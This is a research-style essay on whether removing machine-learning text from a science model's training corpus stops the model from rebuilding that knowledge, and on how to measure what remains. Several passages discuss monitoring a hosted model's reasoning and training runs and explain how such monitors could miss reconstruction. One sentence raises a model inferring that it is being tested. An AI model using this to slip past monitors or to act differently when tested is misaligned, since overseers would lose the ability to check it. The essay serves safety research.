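To find such numbers itself, a model would need computing power, a large body of text to train on, and a way to launch training runs and read the results. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, gave models from late 2025 all of these. One task was to speed up the training of a tiny language model with 124 million weights. The starting recipe took 35.9 minutes to reach a target loss. Claude 4.5 Opus proposed and tested ideas over ten rounds and cut that to 19.7 minutes, while the best human recipe took 2.1 minutes. Each round had 80 ideas with 25 minutes of training each, so the full search comes to about 330 hours of machine time.

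These models had presumably trained on plenty of machine learning text, and they still needed the trials. In earlier work that Si and colleagues cite, experts found that language models' research ideas often looked convincing but didn't work when tested. Some of the useful results would also have been hard to predict. In a second task, on teaching a small model mathematics, Claude 4.5 Sonnet found that a simpler training rule than the standard one worked better in that setup. With careful tuning, the simpler rule raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%.

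The leading companies spend far more on trials than on the training runs that produce finished models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with 9.6% going to final training runs. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Budgets have since grown, and Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitments for all computing in 2026 at about $50 billion.

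Filtering out the published results of such experiments removes information that a user with a few chips can't reproduce. A company that could afford to repeat the experiments would already employ people who know the answers. A filtered model with modest computing power could still learn a good deal from small networks, such as which learning rates make training fail. But people find out by experiment whether those lessons hold for a model a thousand times larger.

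### Models that had to reinvent an algorithm

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing reconstruction in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*. They tested three models with 4 to 12 billion weights on 20 classic algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. For each algorithm, they trained a model to stop revealing anything about it, then gave the model programming problems that call for that algorithm. A program counted as a success only if it gave correct answers within a time limit. The model could run code, and when it failed, a second copy of the model explained what had gone wrong. The table shows the average success rate over the 20 algorithms.

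| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

For 9 of the 20 algorithms, no model ever succeeded without hints. These included Strassen's algorithm, which multiplies matrices using fewer multiplications, but also Moore's voting method, which finds the majority item in a list with a single counter and takes only a few lines of code. Given step-by-step hints, Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved the voting problems every time, so it could write the program easily and had lacked only the idea. A user who knows the idea can therefore remove much of the obstacle by putting it in the prompt, as with other knowledge.

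The two Qwen models are the same size, but the one that reasons at length before answering succeeded more than four times as often without hints. The developer of a science model would surely train it to reason well, and that training may restore some of the machine learning ability that filtering the corpus removed.

Zhao and colleagues treat their success rates as a rough upper limit on what these models could invent, because unlearning may leave traces of the algorithm behind. The problems also specified how fast the algorithm had to be, which implied that such an algorithm existed. But these models are far weaker than current frontier models. Backpropagation also looks more like Dijkstra's method, which Gemma recovered in 88.3% of attempts, than like Strassen's, since it mainly requires doing familiar steps in a sensible order. Designing a full transformer requires many more ideas, and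 a model would need trials to learn which ones are worth keeping.

A model that never saw the subject avoids the problem of leftover traces. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-weight model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. That text contains plenty of calculus but, if the dates are right, nothing about digital computers. They showed models of this kind some short Python programs and asked for new ones. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. For instance, given a function that shifts letters forward by five places, the model wrote the reverse by changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger models did better, but the improvement was slow.

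This is a harsher test than a machine learning filter would be, because a science-only model would know how to program. Errors in the scanned text also slow learning considerably. The model knew about the United Nations and the division of Germany, which it can only have learned from later text that slipped past the filter. If it had written a clever program, Levine and colleagues would have had to rule out leakage before calling the result reconstruction.

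The number of steps a model has to take also matters. In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and Gao (2026) trained a small model to predict a paper's main insight from the earlier papers it builds on. Another model, which compares abstracts by likely citations, ranked its predictions above the untrained version's 68% of the time. Each prediction goes one step beyond the known literature, but a filtered model would have to take many steps in a row to get from kernel regression to a modern language model. If it had an 80% chance of getting each of ten steps right, it would get all ten right about 11% of the time. In mathematics it can improve those odds greatly by checking each step and trying again, but when the check is a training run, every retry takes computing power.

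### Joining scattered clues

Models can also draw conclusions during training, without writing out any reasoning. In 2024 Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and several known ones, and the model could then say that the city was Paris. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), language models can infer a hidden value from evidence spread across their training data. In that paper's own experiments, models also used facts from earlier training to make sense of examples they saw later.

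A filter may keep pages that are harmless individually but together teach a model something about how to train language models. A physics paper might mention the size of a network, a supercomputing report the number of chips and the length of the run, and an energy study the electricity bill. A model could also learn about itself this way. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) raises the possibility that a model could work out from scattered, seemingly unimportant facts that people are testing it.

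The same paper also re-examined several published examples and found that adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations could produce the same behaviour. In those cases, training seems to have pushed the model towards something it could already represent. The model knew about Paris before this training, for example, so the distances only had to identify it. A model trained without machine learning text would have no existing concept of a transformer for the clues to identify, so it would probably find this kind of inference much harder than these results suggest.

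Scattered clues can also lead a model to false conclusions. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five language models and traced both correct inferences and invented facts to the models' tendency to associate ideas that occur together, whether or not one causes the other. A filtered model asked about training large networks might therefore apply rules from classical optimization that don't carry over, such as Robbins and Monro's condition that step sizes must keep shrinking.

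### The same content in two vocabularies

A model may learn a piece of mathematics under its statistical name and still fail to connect it with a question about machine learning. Howe and Wingate (*Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, 2026) studied an extreme version of this problem. They made up to eight copies of every token in an English vocabulary and used only one set of copies in each passage, so the model saw the same language in up to eight forms that shared no tokens.

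The models largely learned each form separately. With eight forms, a model with 42 million weights took five times as many training steps to reach one particular level of loss as it did with ordinary English. The models were capable of a solution shared across the forms, but ordinary training, which starts from random values, didn't reach it. When all the copies of a word started training with identical internal values, the model needed no extra training steps.

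Howe and Wingate then added passages that appeared in two forms side by side, like a text with its translation. The models soon learned to translate almost perfectly, but in most settings this didn't make them better at predicting either form. With eight forms and a model of about a billion weights, the translations began to help only when they made up half the data. With two forms, adding more translations made prediction slightly worse.

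Shao and colleagues found that a small number of parallel documents restored most of a model's ability to translate. Their finding seems to conflict with this, but it concerns translation, which Howe and Wingate's models also learned easily. Together, the results suggest that a few pages equating weight decay with ridge regression could teach a model to convert a question from one vocabulary to the other. Those pages might not be enough to merge the two subjects inside the model, so it could answer better when it writes out the conversion first.

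Machine learning and statistics are much closer to each other than Howe and Wingate's artificial languages are. They share English, algebra and often the same equations, which help a model connect them. Howe and Wingate also say that the effect may disappear in larger models, although they cite evidence that frontier models answering without written reasoning often can't recall in one language a fact they learned only in another.

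Names affect how well models perform even within one language. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) asked a model with 20 billion weights which of two rival explanations in a scientific dispute was a genuine reinterpretation of the evidence. The model was right 87% of the time when the text used the real names and 48% when it used made-up ones, with 50% expected from guessing. The test covered only five cases, two of them invented. Zhao and colleagues saw a smaller effect, an average drop of 23 percentage points in the success rate, when they blocked models from writing an algorithm's name but left their knowledge intact.

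A filtered model would not have machine learning terms to help it find the right mathematics. This would deter a casual user who asks about "attention heads", but it would be much less of an obstacle to someone who knows both machine learning and mathematics and can ask for a weighted average with a learned measure of similarity.

### How much calculus would have to go?

A developer might try to prevent reconstruction by also removing anything the model could use to reconstruct the subject. In *Unlearning as Ablation*, Yang (2025) calls this larger set the forget-closure of a result, which includes the result itself, every rewording of it, the intermediate results that imply it, and the longer chains of reasoning that lead to it. Yang proposed removing the whole set to test scientific ability. If a model can still derive the result from permitted axioms, and a computer can check the proof,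 the model has done more than remember. Zhao and colleagues tried a weaker form of this, suppressing each algorithm but not everything that leads to it.

As a guide to filtering, the closure shows how much a developer would have to delete. For backpropagation, it grows as follows.

| What to remove | Examples | What a science model would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statements | Tutorials, papers and code on backpropagation | Very little |
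| The same method under other names | The adjoint method, reverse-mode differentiation | A standard way to fit weather and ocean simulations to observations |
| Results that imply it | The chain rule for several variables | Much of mechanics, thermodynamics and error analysis |
| What those results rest on | Derivatives, matrix multiplication | Nearly all quantitative science |

Stopping at the chain rule wouldn't work either. Anyone who knows what a derivative is can recover the one-variable version by making a small change $h$ to the input:

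$$f(g(x+h)) \approx f\big(g(x) + g'(x)\,h\big) \approx f(g(x)) + f'(g(x))\,g'(x)\,h.$$

The factor in front of $h$ is the derivative given by the chain rule. With several variables, matrices replace $f'$ and $g'$, and multiplying them in the order that takes less computation gives backpropagation again.

Yang's definition is hard to apply in mathematics, because every theorem follows from the axioms if the chain of reasoning is long enough. Taken literally, the definition would include in the closure even the axioms that the test permits. Someone has to decide how many steps away is far enough, and backpropagation is so few steps away that no cut-off would be useful. A developer may as well remove the direct statements and accept that a good model can work out the rest.

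Keeping a model from working out experimental knowledge would require removing much less text. For example, no theorem in statistics implies the rule of thumb of twenty training tokens per weight. A model could infer the rule from enough reports of training runs, and might guess it from a few dozen product descriptions that list weights and tokens. But nearly all of that text is about machine learning, so a developer could remove it without removing calculus.

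### Can a filter separate the harmful part at all?

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that removing knowledge can't reliably remove dangerous abilities. An ability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, most of them harmless, whereas a fact may be confined to a few documents. A model that has lost its knowledge of security exploits might rebuild it from the basic programming concepts that make it useful. If A and B together imply C, a model that knows both and can reason can work out C. Preventing this requires removing A or B, or making the model worse at reasoning.

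This argument is very hard to answer for the shared mathematics. If A is the chain rule, B is matrix multiplication and C is backpropagation, all three options would ruin a science model. The argument is much weaker for knowledge specific to building large models, because no A and B in the statistics literature imply the right mixture of training data. Barez and colleagues also wrote about unlearning, and they give reasons to expect reconstruction but don't measure how often it happens. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, small models failed to rebuild nearly half of the algorithms even though they still had the relevant programming knowledge.

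Supporters of filtering reply that it helps even if a model can rebuild the missing knowledge. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues make this case for virology in their discussion of GRAM, the method with removable modules. A model that has memorized an answer can give it at once, but a model without the knowledge has to take in a large amount of material and reason its way there, which takes computing power. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also watch that material and step in before the model gives dangerous instructions. In one of Zhao and colleagues' runs, a model took 11 rounds of attempts and corrections to arrive at something like Dijkstra's method, which gives a monitor a lot of material to examine.

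The extra work is needed only once, though, because the user can save a derived method and paste it into the next conversation or use it to fine-tune the model. Monitoring is also harder for machine learning than for virology, because deriving backpropagation looks like doing calculus. A monitor would have to draw the same blurred boundary that a topic classifier fails to draw. If the model connects clues without writing out the steps, the monitor also has no reasoning to check.

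Reconstructing the experimental part of machine learning is easier to detect, because it requires running training jobs. A developer who hosts a science-only model can limit its access to chips and will notice if it starts hundreds of short runs that differ only in their learning rates. If the weights are public, the user supplies the chips and the developer can't see the runs.

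## How could the remaining machine learning ability be measured?

No single test could show how much machine learning a filtered model still knows. A model that predicts machine learning papers badly might still solve machine learning problems phrased as statistics, and a model that fails an exam might pass it with a textbook in the prompt. A developer would need several tests and several models to compare. The tests below run roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest, starting with how well the model predicts papers and ending with how much training it needs to recover the subject. Most of the measurements come from medicine, biology and proteins.

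### Which models to compare

In the example of the 500-billion-token science corpus, the filter removed 44.5 billion tokens, more than half of them about other subjects. A model trained on the rest might do worse at machine learning partly because it had less text overall. The developer can check this by training another model on the original corpus with 44.5 billion tokens removed at random. To measure how much of the remaining ability depends on statistics, optimization and computational science, the developer could train a further model on the filtered corpus with those fields removed too. The exam scores in this table are invented.

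| Text removed from the corpus | Score on a machine learning exam |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 44.5 billion tokens at random | 79% |
| 44.5 billion tokens chosen by the machine learning filter | 45% |
| Machine learning and all the neighbouring fields | 30% |

On these figures, the smaller corpus accounts for 1 point of the drop and the choice of text for another 34. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the filtered model is still 20 points above chance, and it loses 15 of those points when the neighbouring fields are removed too. Some of those 15 points may come from leakage rather than reconstruction, because removing optimization also removes papers on stochastic optimization that a machine learning filter misses. To estimate the leakage, the developer could use Shilov and colleagues' method for Spanish, training a few small models on known amounts of machine learning text to see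 how much ability 0.4 billion missed tokens would normally produce. The model trained without the neighbouring fields also needs its own random control, because its corpus is smaller still.

Chance also affects the measured difference between the filtered and unfiltered models. Maiwald and colleagues pretrained each of their models only once, as did Glarou and Jaggi, so neither group can say how much two runs would differ if only the random starting weights changed. Pretraining the filtered and unfiltered models two or three times each would give some idea.

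### Loss on machine learning papers

The easiest test is to measure the model's loss on machine learning papers that appeared after the developer collected the corpus, so the corpus can't contain copies of them. The test set also needs cleaning, because machine learning papers contain plenty of ordinary English and general mathematics, which would dilute any effect of the filter. Rathi and Radford had a language model remove the non-medical documents from their medical test set, then removed unrelated tokens from the rest.

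A model can have a high loss on a machine learning paper just because it lacks the vocabulary. Suppose one token in twenty is a machine learning term, and the filtered model gives it a probability of one in a thousand where the unfiltered model gives one in ten. The loss on that token rises by $\ln 100 = 4.6$, so the average loss over the paper rises by 0.23, even if the filtered model predicts every other token equally well and may be able to follow the argument. A low loss can also mislead, because a model can predict how a methods section usually reads without being able to design the experiment.

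The developer should report the loss separately for topics such as tokenizers, optimizers and distributed training, and within each topic for terms, equations and ordinary prose. If the loss is higher only on the terms, the filter has probably removed little more than vocabulary.

### Compute slowdown

A difference of 0.23 in loss is hard to interpret, so researchers often convert it into compute. Let $L_f(C_f)$ be the loss of a filtered model trained with $C_f$ arithmetic operations, and let $C_b$ be the number of operations that an unfiltered baseline needs to reach the same loss. Then

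$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b}, \qquad \text{where } L_b(C_b) = L_f(C_f).$$

Rathi and Radford invert this fraction in their appendix, so the slowdown they report is its reciprocal. To find $C_b$, they train unfiltered models of several sizes, plot loss against compute on log-log axes, and connect the points with straight lines.

For example, suppose that unfiltered models reach a loss of 3.2 with $10^{18}$ operations and 2.6 with $10^{20}$, and that a filtered model trained with $10^{21}$ has a loss of 2.9. The baseline's loss falls as $C^{-\alpha}$, with

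$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(3.2/2.6)}{\ln 100} \approx 0.045.$$

Going from 3.2 to 2.9 then takes $(3.2/2.9)^{1/0.045}$, or about 8.9 times the compute. So $C_b$ is $8.9 \times 10^{18}$ and the slowdown is about 113. An unfiltered model could predict machine learning papers as well as the filtered model with less than 1% of the compute. This doesn't mean the filtered model would take 113 times as long to do machine learning research.

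The number is also very sensitive to small changes in loss. Along a straight line of this kind,

$$\text{slowdown} = \left(\frac{L_f(C_f)}{L_b(C_f)}\right)^{1/\alpha},$$

and $1/\alpha$ is about 22 here. A loss 1% above the baseline's gives a slowdown of 1.25, and a loss 10% above it gives a slowdown of about 8. On the same line, an unfiltered model trained with $10^{21}$ operations would have a loss of 2.34. Adding the 0.23 that came purely from unfamiliar terms raises that by about 10%, so missing vocabulary alone could produce an eightfold slowdown. A developer could calculate the figure twice, with and without the machine learning terms, and see how much of it survives.

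### Question sets

Exam questions come closer to testing knowledge, if the model can handle the format. Before fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, Rathi and Radford's largest models scored 23% on similar questions, about what guessing would give. After fine-tuning, they scored 66%. A model without this fine-tuning may therefore score at chance on a machine learning exam even if it has learned a good deal of machine learning.

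A filter could also make the multiple-choice format less familiar to a model by removing documents that contain quizzes. To check whether this explained the filtered model's lower score, *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that its keyword list flagged. Both models gained about 2 points on the hazardous biology questions and the gap between them stayed at nearly 10 points, so the filtered model did know less biology.

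Multiple-choice scores can also be too high. In another test, *Deep Ignorance* used 32 spare questions to find a small adjustment to a model's internal activations that made the model answer correctly more often. The adjustment worked surprisingly well on new questions when the model could see the four options, but not when it couldn't. The paper suggests that the adjustment may have improved the model's test-taking rather than its knowledge of biology.

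An exam can show what the filter removed only if the unfiltered model does well on it. *Deep Ignorance*'s unfiltered model scored about 43% on the questions that were hard to guess. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 64.6%. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller models, even unfiltered, did too badly on exam questions for the results to be informative. Glarou and Jaggi avoided this problem by measuring the loss on the correct answer, which can change while the model's accuracy stays near chance.

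### One problem in two vocabularies

An ordinary machine learning exam can't distinguish a model that lacks the mathematics from one that has never seen the terms. Pairs of questions could do so by posing the same problem, with the same numbers and answer, once in machine learning terms and once without them.

| Statistical or numerical wording | Machine learning wording | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A kernel regression gives three data points weights of 1, 1 and 2. Their responses are 4, 8 and 10. What is the estimate? | An attention head gives three tokens unnormalized weights of 1, 1 and 2. Their values are 4, 8 and 10. What is the output? | 8 |
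| You minimize $5x^2$ by gradient descent. Above what step size do the iterates diverge? | Near its minimum, the loss is $5w^2$. Above what learning rate does training diverge? | 0.2 |
| In a ridge regression, the noise variance doubles and your prior for the parameters stays the same. By what factor should the penalty change? | You train a linear network with squared loss and an L2 penalty. The label noise variance doubles and your prior for the weights stays the same. By what factor should the penalty change? | 2 |

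A third version of each question would keep the machine learning wording and add a short glossary. These invented scores show how the results might look.

| Model | Statistical wording | Machine learning wording | With a glossary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 70% | 71% | 71% |
| Filtered, lacks the vocabulary | 69% | 45% | 67% |
| Filtered, lacks the ability | 47% | 45% | 46% |

The model in the second row is nearly as capable as the unfiltered one for any user who knows some statistics. The model in the third row lacks the shared mathematics, probably because the filter also deleted much of statistics and optimization. That would be a failure for a science-only model, even if it scored as low as intended on a machine learning exam.

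The questions need to be tested on the unfiltered model too, because if it does much worse on one wording, that wording is harder for reasons unrelated to the filter. The pairs cover only the mathematics that the fields share, so knowledge specific to building large models needs a separate set of questions.

Small gaps between the two wordings mean very little. Suppose the filtered model answers 108 of 200 questions correctly in statistical wording and 100 of 200 in machine learning wording, a gap of 4 points. If the two sets were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

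$$\sqrt{\frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{200} + \frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{200}} \approx 0.050.$$

The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 9.8 points either way, so a gap of 4 points is well within chance.

Pairing the questions helps because the gap depends only on the pairs where the model got one version right and the other wrong. If 24 pairs go one way and 16 the other, the difference is still 8 questions. Its standard error is about $\sqrt{40}/200$, or 3.2 points, and the margin is 6.2 points, so the gap could still be due to chance. It would exceed the margin only if the two versions disagreed on about a dozen pairs, with ten going one way and two the other. With unpaired sets, the developer would need about 1,200 questions in each to bring the margin down to 4 points, and roughly twice as many to have a good chance of detecting a real gap of that size.

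### Practical engineering tasks

Several benchmarks test engineering skill more directly by giving the model engineering tasks. MLE-bench uses 75 contests from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the most accurate model. In PaperBench, an AI agent must reproduce 20 machine learning papers, writing the code itself. RE-Bench compares agents with human experts on seven open-ended research engineering problems.

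One of their successors is Replica, a set of 310 tasks built from 100 papers and introduced in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026). Each task hides one results figure and gives the agent an hour, internet access and a seventh of an H200 chip to recreate it. Few of the original experiments fit into an hour on that hardware, so the agent usually has to design a smaller one that still tests the paper's claim. Another model grades the attempt, partly on whether the experiment does what the paper describes and whether the agent behaved honestly.

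Falck and colleagues also trained an agent with 27 billion weights, called Faraday, on 242 of the tasks, all from machine learning papers. The other 68 came from papers that apply AI to science. Faraday beat agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks and 60% of the science ones.

Faraday did this with GPT-5.5 as a coding tool. If a developer tested a filtered model that way, the tool could supply most of the machine learning knowledge and the internet could supply the rest. The tasks are therefore worth running both with and without the tool and the internet. The score without them depends on what the model itself learned, while the score with them shows what a user could achieve.

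The models in the filtering experiments would score close to zero on all of these benchmarks, filtered or not. Rathi and Radford's models process 2,048 tokens at a time, so a 10,000-token paper wouldn't fit. *Deep Ignorance*'s models were not separately fine-tuned to follow instructions. These tasks also require many consecutive steps. If a task has 20 steps and an unfiltered model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes $0.7^{20}$, or 0.08%, of its attempts. A filtered model that gets each step right 50% of the time succeeds about once in a million attempts. Over 75 contests, both models would almost certainly score zero, even though the filter made a large difference to every step.

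A developer working with small models could test the steps separately instead. The model might have to find the error in a 30-line training loop, explain why a loss curve jumps, or choose which of two experiments to run next. If one model scored 70% and the other 50%, a few hundred questions would show the gap clearly. The test should also include steps from other kinds of scientific programming, such as debugging a fluid simulation. If the filtered model has become equally bad at those, the filter has damaged its programming ability in general.

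Tests of small steps don't measure planning, which may matter most in research. Finding out whether the ability to plan survives filtering would require a filtered model large enough to attempt whole tasks.

### A textbook in the prompt

The open-book questions in *Deep Ignorance* showed that filtered models could find a fact in an abstract. A harder test would give each model a textbook chapter and a question whose answer follows from the chapter but isn't stated in it, such as how to change a training schedule when the batch size doubles. For comparison, each model should also answer the question with no chapter and with an unrelated chapter of the same length.

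Suppose that giving the models a chapter on machine learning raises the filtered model's score from 30% to 60% and the unfiltered model's from 65% to 70%. The filter then lowers the score by 35 points without the chapter, but by only 10 points for a user who can supply it. Testing the models with the chapter is probably closer to how people would use a science-only model than testing them from memory.

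The test is too easy if the chapter contains the answer and too hard for a small model that reads long passages badly. The unfiltered model's score would show either problem. The test also assumes the user knows which chapter to supply, and a chemist with a failed training run may not.

In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger (2024) expects more capable models to be better at rediscovering removed knowledge and at relearning it from the prompt. A developer should therefore repeat this test with every new generation of model, even if the filter hasn't changed.

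### Fine-tuning on some facts and testing others

A model may have knowledge that none of these tests reveal. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a way to look for such knowledge so they could test whether unlearning deletes facts from a model or only stops it from stating them.

They began with facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century. After applying an unlearning method to all of them, they fine-tuned the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. The 628 answers say nothing about the 157, so if the model suddenly gets the 157 right, it must have known them all along. Their measure is

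$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts}}{\text{original model's accuracy on the same facts}},$$

with both models fine-tuned on the same 628 questions first. For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods they tried, as long as the methods did little harm to other knowledge. Nearly everything that the model seemed to have forgotten was still there.

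A control experiment checked whether the fine-tuning was teaching the held-out facts. It applied the same procedure to invented people with random years of birth, using a model that had never seen any of them. The model's best score on the held-out birth years was 31.2%, against 25% for guessing. Part of the excess probably comes from reporting the best result over many training settings.

This test means something slightly different for a filtered model, which was never trained to forget anything. If the filter were perfect and the facts were independent, fine-tuning on some machine learning facts should not help the model answer questions about the others. If it does help, the most likely reason is that the filter missed some text, from which the model learned facts that it doesn't normally produce. The test would therefore detect leakage well, and a developer could run it topic by topic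 to find where the filter is weakest.

Choosing independent facts would be the hard part. Most of the shared mathematics is unsuitable because one result implies another. Details of published training runs, such as a particular model's number of layers or vocabulary size, are better, but even these follow patterns. After 600 examples, a model may have learned that vocabulary sizes are often multiples of 64 and that a few learning rates are very common, and it can then guess well about runs it has never read about. The wrong options should therefore follow the same patterns. As a control, the developer could run the procedure on training runs published after the corpus was collected. Neither model can know the details of those runs, so any score above 25% comes from educated guessing or chance.

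The recovery rate also needs adjusting for guesses, because a model that knew nothing would still score 25%. If the unfiltered model scores 70% after fine-tuning and the filtered one 35%, the unadjusted rate is 50%, but a model that only guessed would have a rate of 36%. Measured from chance, the filtered model has recovered $(35-25)/(70-25)$, or 22%. This figure would be rough, since Deeb and Roger put the uncertainty on each accuracy at up to about 5.5 points, with only 157 held-out questions and two runs.

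This method mostly can't measure practical skill. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example of an ability that is hard to divide into independent parts, and debugging a training run would be just as hard to divide. Wei and colleagues ran a similar experiment with viruses, but related viruses share much of their sequence, so the DNA model's success on a missing species could reflect new learning rather than hidden knowledge. Roger's post suggests partly solving this problem by testing the facts that many skills depend on. For example, a model must know Python's syntax to write Python, and the meaning of common error messages to fix a distributed training run.

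One reader of the post suggested that if someone removed every fact about Harry Potter from a model, the surrounding knowledge might still outline what was missing, and a little fine-tuning could restore it. Roger replied that such a model wouldn't be safe anyway, since an attacker could restore the knowledge just as easily. Removing machine learning would leave an unusually well-defined gap, because the model would still know the neighboring fields of statistics, optimization and numerical computing.

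### What it takes to restore the subject

For a model with public weights, the most informative measure is the amount of fine-tuning needed to bring the filtered model up to the unfiltered model's level. Published figures vary enormously. In this table, the shares of pretraining and the token count for proteins are calculated from the studies' other figures.

| Study and filtered subject | Weights in the model | What the model had to match | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining tokens |
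|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine | 1.03 billion | Loss on medical papers | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Shilov and colleagues, biology | 254 million | Loss on biology articles | 85 million | 2.3% |
| *Deep Ignorance*, hazardous biology | 6.9 billion | Score on expert questions | Over 305 million | Over 0.06% |
| Maiwald and colleagues, viral proteins | 3 billion | Loss on viral proteins | 0.8–1.3 billion | 0.2–0.4% |

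Rathi and Radford report their results relative to unlearning, so the results don't fit in the table. The figure for *Deep Ignorance* is a lower limit, because its filtered models never caught up. The protein tokens are amino acids, which carry much less information than words.

Dividing by the amount of pretraining doesn't remove the differences. Glarou and Jaggi's figure is still the smallest by far, but the figure for Shilov and colleagues' much smaller model becomes the largest. Part of the difference comes from what each team required the model to match. A hundred thousand tokens is about ten papers, which can't contain much of medicine, but they can teach a model how medical papers are laid out and which words are common in them, and that alone lowers the loss. An expert question about a particular virus requires a particular fact that the model must already have come across.

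Glarou and Jaggi's own results show how far the two measures can diverge. They trained their DETER models to predict medical text badly, as well as applying the filter. They then fine-tuned the two largest well past the point where these matched the unfiltered model on medical papers, but both were still worse on medical exam answers than models that had only the filter. Maiwald and colleagues' largest model needed between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations) to match the loss on viral proteins, but only 5 to 7 to match the ranking of mutations.

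The result also depends on whether the unfiltered baseline gets the same extra training. Glarou and Jaggi trained the filtered model on ten medical papers and compared it with an unfiltered model that hadn't trained on them. If the unfiltered model had also trained on them, its loss would probably have fallen too, and the filtered model would have had a larger gap to close. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by fine-tuning both models. Maiwald and colleagues checked for it afterwards by training their restored model and the unfiltered one on the same laboratory measurements. The two models' correlations with new viral measurements were then within 0.001 of each other, so in that case the filtered model had caught up.

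Larger models usually have more lost ability to recover, so they need more fine-tuning, but the effect of size also depends on how researchers express the amount of fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining to recover, but they had given those models more pretraining text, so the same number of fine-tuning tokens was a smaller share. Maiwald and colleagues gave models of every size the same 315 billion tokens and found that larger models needed a larger share.

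Some of the spread comes from how hard each team tried to find effective training settings and how often it tested its models. *Deep Ignorance* used a single learning rate of 0.00002, whereas the two teams that worked on medicine searched for the fastest one. Such a search can change the result. Deeb and Roger tested a model that other researchers had specifically protected against fine-tuning, and the protection failed once they tried enough learning rates and training lengths. Maiwald and colleagues tested their models only every 500 steps, or 131 million tokens, so they could not have observed a recovery as quick as Glarou and Jaggi's.

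For a machine learning filter, the developer could fine-tune the filtered and unfiltered models on the same papers and track how both change on the paired questions, the separate engineering steps and the loss. A curve for each would be more informative than one number. The tests should also cover the retained domains, because restoring one subject can make a model worse at others. When Maiwald and colleagues restored viral proteins in a 650-million-weight model, its loss on other proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026, a larger change than filtering had caused.

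Training on papers may not be the fastest way to restore a practical skill. Falck and colleagues trained Faraday by having it attempt tasks and rewarding the better attempts, and 242 machine learning tasks were enough to improve its work on science papers outside the training set. Someone could train a science-only model to do machine learning engineering in the same way, so a test that retrains the model only on papers might greatly overestimate how much training it takes to restore the ability.
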